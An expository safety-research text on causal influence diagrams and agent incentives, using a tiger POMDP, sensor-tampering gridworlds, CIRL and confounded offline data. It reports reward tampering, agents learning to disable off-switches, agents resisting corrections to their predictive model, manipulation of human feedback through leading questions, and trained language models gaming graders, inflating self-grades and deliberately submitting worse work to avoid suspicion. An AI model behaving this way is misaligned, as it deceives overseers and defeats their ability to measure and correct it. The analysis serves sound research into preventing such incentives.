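Everitt and colleagues prove their tests for control and response incentives only for diagrams with a single decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a theorem for several decisions, but it covers the value of observations, not of influence. To apply the tests to an unrolled diagram, one has to turn it into a single-decision problem, which can be done in two ways.

One can treat the whole policy as a single choice. Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw such a diagram in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, with one decision node for the policy and arrows from it to the actions, which become chance nodes. In the tiger problem, this diagram shows that the agent cannot influence S₁ through its policy but may gain by influencing every later position and sound. It does not show at which step the agent has this incentive.

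The other way is to examine one decision at a time and fix the policies for the rest, as in the calculation for the first sound. The answer can then depend on which policies one fixes. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an incentive to control the second. If it has set the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive. Similarly, if the agent in the tiger problem will listen at every later decision regardless of what it hears, it has no reason to influence the sounds.

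The test can still rule out incentives whatever policies the agent follows at its other decisions. Carey shows that if those decisions are turned into chance nodes and the diagram then has no directed path from the remaining decision through X to a utility node, there is no instrumental control incentive on X at that decision.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the test in this way to compare two training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises each action for all the rewards that follow it, so the agent may have an incentive to control every later state. The paper's method optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which scores how useful the action seems for the future. This removes the later rewards from the objective, along with any incentive to control the states that affect only those rewards.

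In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write test cases that were trivial to pass under ordinary training but not under their new method, which also led to programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The new method still leaves an incentive to win the overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad action look useful. The researchers also note that removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the trained system will avoid the unwanted behavior.

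### Paths through the world and paths through an observation

A path from a decision to a later reward can run through the state of the world, as in D₂ → S₃ → R₃, or through an observation and the agent's later decision, as in D₁ → O₂ → D₃ → R₃. Both pass the test, but the agent has a different reason to act in each case.

In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues give the rule that if every path from a variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. Such a variable can affect the reward only by changing what the agent does. Since the agent could already choose any of its actions, it gains only if the variable helps it choose the right one for the situation.

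In the tiger problem, forcing the tiger to start on the left would raise the best total from 2.72 to 8, because the agent could open the right door straight away and then listen twice. Forcing the first sound to come from the left would lower the best total to −3, because the sound would no longer reveal anything. Making that sound perfectly accurate would raise the total to 8, so the agent gains from a more accurate sound but not from choosing which side it comes from.

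An observation must also carry information about something that affects the reward to be worth improving. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Improving the tracker's firmware is valuable because it makes the step count a better guide to the user's physical activity, which affects the user's fitness. The program also sees an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. Improving this estimate has no value, because the program already has the step count.

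The example also includes a variable that is worth observing but not worth changing. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise that the tracker may have missed, but dirtying the clothes without exercising does nothing for the user's fitness.

In the tiger problem, the first listen helps the agent only through the observation it provides, since replacing the tiger's position left the total at 2.72. The second listen also helps by leaving the tiger where it is, along the path D₂ → S₃ → R₃, because the first sound would otherwise be out of date. Suppose the agent heard the tiger on the left and listens again. From that point on, it expects a total of 3.72. If the tiger moved at random, as it does after the agent opens a door, but the agent still heard its new position with the usual accuracy, the expected total would be −4.75.

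A variable can lie on both kinds of path. For instance, if the environment computed the reward from the sound, the sound would also have an arrow to the reward, and the agent could gain by making the sound less accurate.

### A microphone the agent can affect

Suppose the agent hears the tiger through a microphone and can influence the microphone's quality before the problem begins. The diagram needs a new decision D₀, a chance node Q for the quality, and a utility node for the price of the agent's choice. Arrows run from D₀ to Q and to the new utility node, and from Q to both sounds. Information links from D₀ to the later decisions let the agent remember which microphone it has.

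Every path from Q to a reward of the original problem runs through a sound and then a decision, for example

D₀ → Q → O₂ → D₃ → R₃.

By the rule above, the agent can gain from influencing the microphone only by hearing better. The best totals, before subtracting the price, are:

| Microphone | Sound is right with probability | Best policy | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0.5 | Listen three times | −3 |
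| Normal | 0.85 | Listen twice, open a door if the sounds agree, otherwise listen | 2.72 |
| Perfect | 1 | Listen once, open the other door, listen | 8 |

If the microphone would otherwise go dead, the agent should be willing to give up to 2.72 − (−3) = 5.72 in reward to protect it. It should be willing to give up to 8 − 2.72 = 5.28 to exchange a normal microphone for a perfect one. The incentive follows from the rewards for opening doors, even though nobody has given the agent the goal of looking after its equipment.

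The value of an improvement depends on the starting point. If the sound is right with probability q, the policy of listening twice and opening a door only if the sounds agree is worth

−88q² + 198q − 102.

This equals −3 at q = 0.75. At lower accuracies the agent does better to listen three times whatever it hears, so its best total is −3 whether the microphone is right 70% of the time or doesn't work at all. If the microphone is right 65% of the time, protecting it adds nothing to the agent's best total, but making it perfect adds 11. Raising the accuracy from 85% to 86% adds 0.48.

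These amounts assume the agent knows how accurate its microphone is. If the microphone failed without the agent knowing, and the agent kept its usual policy, the two sounds would agree half the time by chance. When they agreed, the agent would in effect open a door at random, for an average reward of −45, so its total would be −2 + 0.5 × (−45) + 0.5 × (−1) = −25. A 10% risk of a failure the agent would notice before starting lowers its expected total by 0.57. The same risk of an unnoticed failure lowers it by 2.77, so the agent should be willing to give up almost five times as much reward to prevent it.

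An agent that optimised each action only for its immediate reward, as in the method of Farquhar and colleagues but without the approval, would give up no reward for the microphone. It would still earn 2.72 in the original problem. At the first two decisions it would listen, because opening a door has a lower expected reward, and at the third it would open a door if the sounds agreed. It would behave the same as the far-sighted agent until it had a chance to affect the microphone.

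### Limits and replies

**A graph can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.** The diagram with the microphone is the same whether the sound is right 85% or 65% of the time, but the agent has a reason to protect the microphone only in the first case. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

In reply, Everitt and colleagues cite a result by the statistician Christopher Meek about dependence between variables. They take it to mean that when a graph allows a dependence or incentive, it is present for almost all choices of probabilities. They suggest that the result could probably be adapted to influence diagrams. Carey treats how often the incentives are present as an open question.

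The microphone example shows that the result cannot extend to every path through a later decision. When the microphone's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.75, the best policy is always to listen, and small changes to the other probabilities and the rewards do not alter this. The agent therefore has no incentive to protect the microphone across a range of values, not just in exceptional cases. The range also depends on the horizon, because an agent with more time could make use of a poor microphone by listening more often.

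**Combining variables into one state node hides the separate paths through them.** If the state Sₜ included both the microphone's quality and the tiger's position, the path Dₜ₋₁ → Sₜ → Rₜ would allow an incentive on the state as a whole. The diagram would not show that the microphone affects the reward only through what the agent hears.

The remedy is to split the node. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues compare an ordinary MDP with one in which the agent can modify its reward function. The second can be seen as an MDP whose state is split into one node for the reward function and another for the rest of the world. Only this finer diagram shows a separate path from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, so the modeller has to decide in advance which parts of the world to give their own nodes.

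Leaving out a variable can also mislead. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, requires a graph used for reasoning about value to include every effect that any two of its variables share. For example, someone might judge the value of drinking orange juice without considering their medication, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. The graph then needs a node for the side effect, and the value of the juice depends on the medication.

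The analysis assumes an agent that optimises the stated utility. Everitt and colleagues defend this assumption by taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. The utility does not have to exist as a number inside the system. They argue that present-day systems already allow this treatment and that more advanced ones increasingly will. In the other 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that behaviour approaches as intelligence increases.

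They admit several gaps in this defence:

- The diagrams do not bring out problems that come from limited reasoning, or from inputs that someone has designed to fool an imperfect system.
- A system may start out behaving like an agent and become less goal-directed after it modifies itself or breaks.
- A large collection of AI services may be very capable together without behaving like a single agent, even if each service does.

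A system that optimises well may still not optimise the diagram that an outsider would draw. An incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem, a general point made in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a 2026 paper on personal AI agents. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) therefore uses influence diagrams to describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the true one.

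The difference matters when people can interrupt an agent or override its actions. According to Everitt and colleagues, an algorithm that tries out whole policies and keeps the best accounts for every causal effect, and learns to disable its off-switch and obscure its policy. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, does neither. It updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, so they don't account for possible interruptions. Results from experiments in small simulated worlds matched these predictions.

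Q-learning also shows that the result can depend on what counts as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner whose action affects the next state and, through it, the reward. If the agent is the whole learner and its utility is the reward, the next state lies on a path from the decision to the utility. If the agent is instead just the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value, its utility is a function of only the current state and the action, and the next state is a side effect. The physical process is the same in both cases, so a harmful effect on the next state is no less likely under the second description.

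## Worked examples: altered sensors and hidden preferences

The agent in the microphone example had no reason to make its microphone less accurate. An agent may have a reason to tamper with a sensor if the environment computes its rewards from the sensor's readings. For example, a self-driving car that earns its reward when its GPS receiver shows the destination could exploit a bug in the receiver to earn the reward without driving there. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues call this *RF-input tampering*, where RF stands for reward function.

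A similar problem arises when rewards depend on what a person wants and the agent must learn this from what the person says or does. Depending on which variables the arrows connect, the agent may get more reward by changing the person's answers.

### The diagram with an alterable sensor

Everitt and colleagues add a chance node, Θᴼₜ, to each time slice. This node describes how the observation depends on the features of the state that matter for the task. The agent's actions can change this node, and the reward depends on the observation instead of the state.

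| Node | Parents |
|---|---|
| State Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Dₜ |
| Sensor Θᴼₜ₊₁ | Θᴼₜ, Sₜ, Dₜ |
| Observation Oₜ | Sₜ, Θᴼₜ |
| Reward Rₜ | Oₜ |
| Decision Dₜ | All observations and decisions so far |

Two directed paths lead from the first decision to the reward at step 2:

D₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

D₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The agent does the task along the upper path and alters the sensor along the lower one. Both paths pass the directed-path test. They also meet at O₂, so a reward function that receives only O₂ gives the same reward for a diamond as for a convincing picture of one. Claim 6 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. The graph can show only that such a goal is possible.

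Some changes to the observations are harmless. The designers expect the camera's view to change when an agent turns its head, for example. Tampering is a change outside the range they intended. The definition is restricted to task-relevant features because of cases like a picture held in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state is unchanged, but it no longer shows where the diamonds are. The modeller has to decide which features matter before the diagram can represent tampering.

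An agent can also earn unintended reward when its sensor is unaltered, if the reward function assigns a high value to a state that nobody wanted. The reward function is then badly specified, and the remedies for tampering do not fix that.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a small world made of square tiles. An agent must bring diamonds to a goal area. It pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and it sees only the four tiles to its upper right. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area.

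Two special tiles alter the agent's observations. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to a visible tile, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

The map contains one real diamond. The agent can push it into the goal area by taking one step up and one to the right, and can then stand still. The rules give these rewards per step once the agent is looking at the goal area:

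| What the agent has done | Real diamonds in the goal area | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the real diamond there | 1 | 1 |
| Left the real diamond and added one fake | 0 | 1 |
| Left the real diamond and added four fakes | 0 | 4 |
| Left the real diamond and tried to add a fifth fake | 0 | 0 |

Faking earns four times as much reward per step but takes longer to set up. Which route is better depends on the horizon and the discount factor, even though the diagram is the same in every case. Suppose adding four fakes and walking to the goal area takes 12 moves, compared with two for the honest route. Over n steps, the honest agent collects n − 2 and the faking agent collects 4(n − 12). The honest agent therefore collects more over 15 steps (13 versus 12) but less over 16 (14 versus 16). In an endless problem with discounting, faking is better when 4γ¹⁰ > 1, which means a discount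 factor γ above about 0.87.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which no such trade-off remains. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that one action always produces an observation worth 1, whatever the state, and that honest actions earn at most r < 1 on average. An agent that always manipulates the sensor then collects 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. If it takes an honest action first, it gets at most r now and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is

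1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r,

which is positive for every discount factor, so even a short-sighted agent manipulates. The gridworld does not meet the conditions, because the agent needs several moves before the full set of fakes is in place.

### Shared and separate sensors

In the gridworld, the agent and the reward function use the same camera, so an agent that tampers with it also degrades its own information. The diagram represents this drawback with paths such as O₂ → D₂ → S₃ → O₃ → R₃, along which an accurate observation helps the agent choose its next action. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive to tamper is somewhat weaker when the sensor is shared than when the sensors are separate.

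A variant of the tiger problem shows both effects. Suppose the reward function detects the tiger's roar with a microphone. When the agent opens a door, the reward is −100 if the microphone picks up a roar and +10 if it picks up silence. Before the first step, the agent can throw a blanket over the microphone, which muffles the roar and changes the −100 to −10. The blanket also keeps the microphone from picking up the faint sounds that the agent listens for, so if the agent has no other way to hear, it learns nothing by listening.

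With a shared microphone and a blanket, the agent can only guess which door to open. Opening one at random has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, so its best total reward is 0. Without the blanket, the best total reward is 2.72, so the agent leaves the microphone alone.

If the agent has its own ears, it still hears correctly with probability 0.85. After one sound, opening the safer door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7. The agent can listen once, open the safer door and then open any door, for an expected total of −1 + 7 + 0 = 6. The blanket is now worth 3.28 to the agent. If the tiger counts as −100, the same behaviour has an expected total of −1 − 6.5 − 45 = −52.5.

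Sharing a sensor gives only weak protection, for two reasons. First, the fake reward may be large enough that the agent doesn't need the information. If the blanket cut the penalty below about 8.2, guessing three times would beat 2.72 even with a shared microphone. In the gridworld, four fake diamonds cover the agent's whole view, and it no longer needs to see.

Timing also matters, because sharing a sensor protects it only while the agent still needs it. If the agent can add the blanket at any point, it can listen once through the shared microphone, cover it, and then open two doors. That gives the same total of 6 as having separate ears.

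### What trained models do

It is no longer safe to assume that reinforcement learning agents are mostly incapable of serious tampering, as Everitt and colleagues described them in 2021. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading script checked for it. The paper also cites a case that Anthropic documented, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

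Africa and Ting tested the effect of the arrow from a model's grade to its reward. They trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer a question and then grade their own answer. The reward was the model's own grade in one condition and an external score in another. On a summarising task, self-grades exceeded the true score by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when it did not. Cutting the arrow removed a large part of the inflation, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, earned rewards near 0.95 for summaries that scored about 0.05. This is an extreme case of an alterable sensor because the model chooses the reading directly.

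Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a gridworld closer to the diamond example. An agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26, but the tomatoes it had actually watered were worth 3.41. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both numbers were 5.01. GPT-5-mini's gap is what one would expect from an agent that uses the tile, but it is weaker evidence of a motive because the prompts did not explain the objective or the rewards.

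### Rewards based on the history

One remedy is to make the reward depend on every observation and decision up to step t, instead of on Oₜ alone. In the diagram, each of these nodes then has an arrow to Rₜ. Because the reward function now receives the agent's actions as well as their apparent results, it can withhold the reward after the agent tampers.

According to Claim 7, if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the tampering problem. The proof relies on the fact that a deterministic policy specifies one action for each history, so the reward function can give reward only if the agent has followed the policy so far. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. An agent that visited the tile for fake diamonds would get no reward from then on.

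The diagram still contains the path through the sensor. The values in the reward function remove the incentive, so a reader could not tell from the graph alone whether a history-based reward works.

The claim is only that a suitable function exists, and it doesn't provide a way to find one. Someone who could specify the right action for every history would have already solved the problem, and could program the agent directly instead of training it. In the tiger problem, they would have to specify actions for seven sequences of sounds.

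A useful reward function would reward success without prescribing the agent's method. In the blanket example, it could count a muffled roar as a full one whenever the history includes the blanket, which restores the best total of 2.72. But this works only if the designers anticipated the use of a blanket. The assumption that a reliable policy exists can also fail, because no policy can perform the task reliably if the environment is random or unknown and the observations reveal too little about it.

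History-based rewards also don't stop an agent from replacing the reward function itself, because the original function can't penalize anything once it has been replaced. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining history-based rewards with an agent that evaluates its plans using its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards.

### Rewards based on beliefs

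The other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the state. The diagram gains the belief nodes used earlier to represent memory, and the arrow into Rₜ now comes from Bₜ. Another node, Θᴾ, has an arrow to each belief. It represents the *predictive model*, which is the agent's knowledge of how the world and its sensors work.

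In the tiger problem, the reward for each action can be its expected reward under the current belief, with the original penalty of −100 for the tiger. If the beliefs are correct, the expected total is the same as for the true rewards. A blanket doesn't move the tiger, so an agent that knows about the blanket gains nothing from it:

| Situation | Best total, reward from the microphone | Best total, reward from the belief |
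|---|---|---|
| No blanket | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Blanket, agent has its own ears | 6 | 2.72 |
| Blanket, shared microphone | 0 | −3 |

Similarly, an agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens remembers doing so. Its belief about the real diamond stays as it was.

**The agent could tamper with its predictive model instead.** Suppose it can install a model that always assigns probability 1 to the tiger being on the left. Opening the right door three times is worth 30 under that model. The remedy is for the agent to evaluate every future situation with its current model. Opening the same door three times without listening is then worth 3 × (−45) = −135, so the change looks disastrous.

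This solution creates a conflict between the agent's present and future selves, because developers may also change the model. A new model may store its beliefs in a different format. Suppose the old model records the probability that the tiger is on the left and the new one records the probability that it is on the right. A reward function written for the old format would treat 0.97 as the probability that the tiger is on the left, and would assign a reward of 6.68 to opening a door whose true expected reward is −96.68.

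Everitt and colleagues consider two kinds of agent. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account that its later decisions will follow whatever model it has by then. Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, along the path

D₁ → Θᴾ₂ → D₂ → B₃ → R₃,

where the current model computes the belief B₃. The agent may resist a change even when the new model is better. Suppose it wrongly believes that its hearing is right 65% of the time, and its developers are about to correct the figure to 85%. After the correction it would listen twice and open a door if the sounds agree. By its present model that policy is worth −10.48, while listening three times is worth −3. The agent would give up as much as 7.48 in reward to block a correction that would really raise its total from −3 to 2.72.

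A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions. Its planning diagram has no directed path from a decision through a future model to a reward. Claim 9 is that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is *private*, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. Privacy fails if, for example, an operator reads the agent's beliefs and shuts it down when they look alarming. The agent may then gain by changing its beliefs, because they affect whether it is shut down. A TI-ignoring agent also does nothing to protect a good model from accidental damage.

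**Claim 9 solves the original tampering problem only if the reward function can read the beliefs correctly.** In the tiger problem, the belief is one number with a known meaning. In a neural network, it may be a long list of internal values. An agent could then earn reward by entering a state that the reward function misreads. Everitt and colleagues argue that a stable predictive model makes correct reading possible in principle, because the relation between states and beliefs stays the same.

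**The beliefs must also contain the facts that matter for the task.** Training a model to predict future observations rewards it for tracking the real diamond only if some future observation might reveal the diamond. This holds in the gridworld because the agent starts with an unobstructed view and can remove the fakes later. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict every later observation without tracking the diamond's location.

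A belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of using beliefs is practical, since the agent has already interpreted its observations.

### Hidden preferences: two diagrams

In the examples so far, the designers knew what they wanted but had difficulty measuring it. *Reward modelling* and *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) are methods for when the agent must learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, such as ratings or demonstrations, and this feedback trains a model that computes the rewards. In CIRL, the person and the agent act in the same environment and try to maximise the same rewards, but only the person knows what they are.

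In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw both methods as variations on an MDP, with a hidden node Θᴴ for the person's preferences. Fₜ is the feedback at step t, and Hₜ is the person's action in CIRL.

| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows Θᴴ | The person | The person |
| Arrows from Θᴴ | To the feedback Fₜ | To the person's actions Hₜ and directly to the rewards Rₜ |
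| Arrows from the person's behaviour | From Fₜ to later rewards | From Hₜ to the next state and, as information links, to the agent's decisions |
| Does the agent see its rewards? | Yes | No, and it may still be unsure of them at the end |

In reward modelling, a person's preferences affect the rewards only through the person's feedback. That feedback also depends on the agent's actions, which creates the path D₁ → F₁ → R₂. The agent may therefore gain by influencing the feedback, whether or not it still reflects what the person wants.

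In CIRL, the arrow from Θᴴ goes straight to the rewards and the agent cannot influence Θᴴ, so changing what the person says does not change what the agent is trying to maximise. According to Claim 4 of the reward-tampering paper, which covers CIRL and similar methods, the agent's only instrumental goal for the person's data is to make it more informative about the preferences. The claim requires that the data has no direct effect on the state or the rewards and reveals nothing about how the world works.

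The CIRL diagram does not meet the first of these conditions, because the person's actions change the next state. If the person can carry a diamond to the goal area, the agent may gain by getting the person to carry it, as well as by learning from what the person does. The claim fits a person who only answers questions better than it fits one who works alongside the agent.

### Asking a person which door to open

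The tiger problem can be adapted to show the difference. A person wants an agent to open one of two doors. Each door is equally likely to be the wanted one, and the person's preference doesn't change. Opening the wanted door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The right-hand door is heavy, so opening it reduces the reward by 5. The agent can ask which door the person wants, which gives a reward of −1, and the person names the wanted door with probability 0.85. The agent can also ask a leading question, which gives the same reward but always gets the answer "left".

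Suppose a crude reward model calculates reward as if the latest answer were true and gives no reward for opening a door before the first answer. Let both agents see the answers, so that the comparison is only between their objectives. The reward-modelling agent asks once and then opens the named door twice. The CIRL agent asks twice, opens a door if the answers agree and otherwise asks again. If the CIRL agent could ask only leading questions, it would learn nothing and never open a door.

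| Agent | Kind of question | Expected total by the agent's objective | Expected total for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Ordinary | 14 | −19 |
| Reward modelling | Leading | 19 | −91 |
| CIRL | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIRL | Leading | −3 | −3 |

The reward-modelling agent gains 5 by asking the leading question, because it then never has to open the heavy door, whereas the CIRL agent loses 3.86 by asking it.

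The agent has an incentive to ask leading questions partly because the reward model is crude. A model that correctly accounted for how the agent obtained each answer would learn nothing from an answer to a leading question, so the agent would gain nothing by asking one. The arrow from feedback to reward makes the incentive possible, but whether it exists depends on the quality of the reward model.

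CIRL relies on the agent to do the same calculation. The agent needs to know how likely each answer is for each possible preference. The designers have to specify these probabilities, because the agent never observes the preferences or the rewards and so can't learn them from experience within the model. One proposal assumes that the person acts approximately rationally, but that assumption can fail once the agent has influenced the person. If the agent believes that answers to leading questions are 85% reliable, then after hearing "left" twice it will open the left door, expecting 6.68 when the true expected value is −45.

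Even a correct CIRL agent may seek information in ways people would not want. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A correct CIRL agent may also ignore a correction it judges uninformative, which is a serious problem if the judgement is wrong.

When the person's wishes and the grader's verdict agree, it is hard to tell from a trained system's behaviour which one it pursues. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They train one copy of the model on invented documents that imply one thing about what the grader rewards, and a second copy on documents that imply the opposite, then compare how the copies act. In CID terms, this resembles an intervention on the model's belief about the reward function.

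Their subjects included checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as training went on.

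## Using the diagram when the environment changes

An agent that predicts its environment accurately can still choose badly, because its predictions may fail when it starts choosing actions it had only observed before, or when part of the environment changes. The diagram's causal arrows help in both cases by showing which probabilities a change affects.

### Records made by someone who saw more

Suppose a person who can see the tiger plays the tiger problem many times, usually opening the safe door and occasionally listening. The records contain the sounds, actions and rewards, but not the tiger's positions. In these records, opening either door always earns 10. A POMDP fitted to them predicts a total of 30 for an agent that opens a door three times. If the agent cannot see the tiger, its true expected total is 3 × (−45) = −135.

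The fitted model describes the records correctly. It gives P(reward | action), the reward to expect after learning that the person opened a particular door. The person's choice is evidence of where the tiger was. The agent needs P(reward | do(action)), the reward to expect if it opens the door itself without knowing where the tiger is. The two differ because the tiger's position is an *unmeasured confounder*, a variable that affects both the action and its outcome but is missing from the records. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) calls this setting a privileged POMDP because whoever made the records had information that the learning agent lacks.

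Ranking the actions from the records can even put them in the wrong order. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, here called A and B. A patient's age, scaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, determines both which treatment the patient gets and whether it works. Doctors give A to patients aged 0.8 or over and B to the rest. A cures anyone younger than 0.4 and, in one version of the example, B cures anyone younger than 0.3. The records leave out the patients' ages.

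| Treatment | Recovery rate in the records | Recovery rate if every patient received it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.3 |

A is the better treatment, but the doctors give it only to patients whom neither treatment would cure. More records would not correct the mistake, because the records would look the same in a second clinic where A never works and B works as before. In that clinic, B would be the better treatment.

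Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this for POMDPs in which unrecorded factors may influence both the actions and their results. For any such environment, there is another that has the same next-observation probabilities and the same average reward after every recorded history but responds differently when an agent intervenes. This is an instance of the *causal hierarchy*, which separates questions about what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had one acted differently. One generally cannot answer questions at a higher level using only data from a lower one.

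In one example, a shop manager sees the stock and orders goods, while an unrecorded operating error affects both the order and the profit. The recorded profit averages 0.1 whatever the manager orders. If an automated system chose the orders without seeing the stock, and the shop was equally likely to be full or empty, the average profit would be 0.5. A rival model in which orders don't affect profit fits the recorded profits just as well.

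### Checking a diagram for hidden causes

The fault is visible in a diagram, provided one draws the information links of whoever made the records. A diagram with only the new agent's links would hide it. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test, the *sequential backdoor condition*, which works as follows:

1. Draw the environment with the record-maker's information links, including any from unrecorded variables.
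2. Choose a decision Dₜ and delete the arrows that leave it.
3. Give each later decision the links that the new agent will have.
4. Check that the earlier decisions, together with the observations available to the new agent so far, d-separate Dₜ from the rewards.
5. Repeat for every decision.

Deleting the arrows out of Dₜ removes the action's effects, so any path from Dₜ to a reward that is still open is a source of misleading correlation. For the person who could see the tiger, no recorded variable blocks the path D₁ ← S₁ → R₁. If the person had only heard the recorded sounds, every remaining path from D₂ would go first through D₁ or O₂. Both are recorded and would block these paths, so the diagram would pass the test.

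Some hidden causes can go unmeasured without biasing the estimated effect of a treatment. Suppose a patient's wealth affects their treatment and diet, and affects recovery only through those two. If the records include diet, adjusting for it blocks the path treatment ← wealth → diet → recovery, so wealth doesn't need to be measured. A simpler, stricter requirement of no unmeasured confounders would exclude these records.

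When a diagram passes, the records are enough to evaluate a new policy, as long as the record-maker sometimes took each action that the policy calls for. One method weights each recorded run by

∏ₜ π(dₜ | hₜ) / P(dₜ | hₜ),

where π is the new policy and P is the frequency of the action in the records. If someone played the tiger problem by choosing each action at random with probability 1/3, one run in 27 would match the policy of listening twice and opening a door if the sounds agree. Each matching run would count 27 times and the others not at all. The weighted average would approach 2.72, but a thousand runs would contain only about 37 useful ones.

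An agent that learns from its own actions avoids the problem because its policy can depend only on what it observes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) accordingly attributes the difference between correlation and causation in this setting to unobserved variables that affect both the agent's actions and other variables.

Partial randomisation is less reliable. Suppose the person who sees the tiger chooses a door at random in a fraction ε of the openings and picks the safe door in the rest. The average recorded reward for opening a door is then 10 − 55ε. With ε = 0.2 it is −1, still far from the true −45. If the records mark which choices were random, one can get the right answer by using only those.

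Training on varied actions may matter more than having a good causal graph. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained 1,240 models to predict how an environment responds to several agents, mixing different amounts of randomness into the agents' actions. More randomness gave more accurate models. Among models trained with the same amount of randomness, those with better causal graphs did not handle unfamiliar behaviour better, although they seemed to when all the models were compared together. The graph helped only when the agents saw part of the environment or when the layout changed, and a corrupted graph was worse than none. In a POMDP, the graph therefore has some value beyond the data, but drawing it wrongly can be worse than leaving it out.

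### When nobody can run the experiment

Random actions may be unethical or too expensive. One alternative is to use *proxies*, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Shi, Zhou and Gu that uses proxies to calculate a valid range for a policy's value in a confounded POMDP. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses them to correct the expected rewards and then builds a substitute model for planning. Both methods need assumptions about how the proxies relate to the hidden variable.

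Another option is *sensitivity analysis*, which estimates how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the clinic, suppose that for either treatment, the recovery rate of the patients who received it differs by at most δ from the rate the other patients would have had on it. Since 80% of patients did not receive A, its recovery rate for everyone could be as high as 0.8δ. The rate for B could be as low as 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.375 − δ), or 0.375 − 0.2δ. With δ = 0.1, these limits are 0.08 and 0.355, so B looks safely better. The limits don't meet until δ = 0.375.

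The true difference for A is 0.5, since half of the patients under 0.8 would have recovered on it. The clinic cannot learn this number from the analysis, only that its preference for B depends on the hidden difference being less than 0.375. Someone who knows how the doctors choose might doubt that the difference is that small.

### A change as an intervention

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies the case where the records are confounded, because the decision-makers used unrecorded information, and the new policy has to work in a different environment. Even with a correct causal model of the old environment, one still has to work out how the change affects that model.

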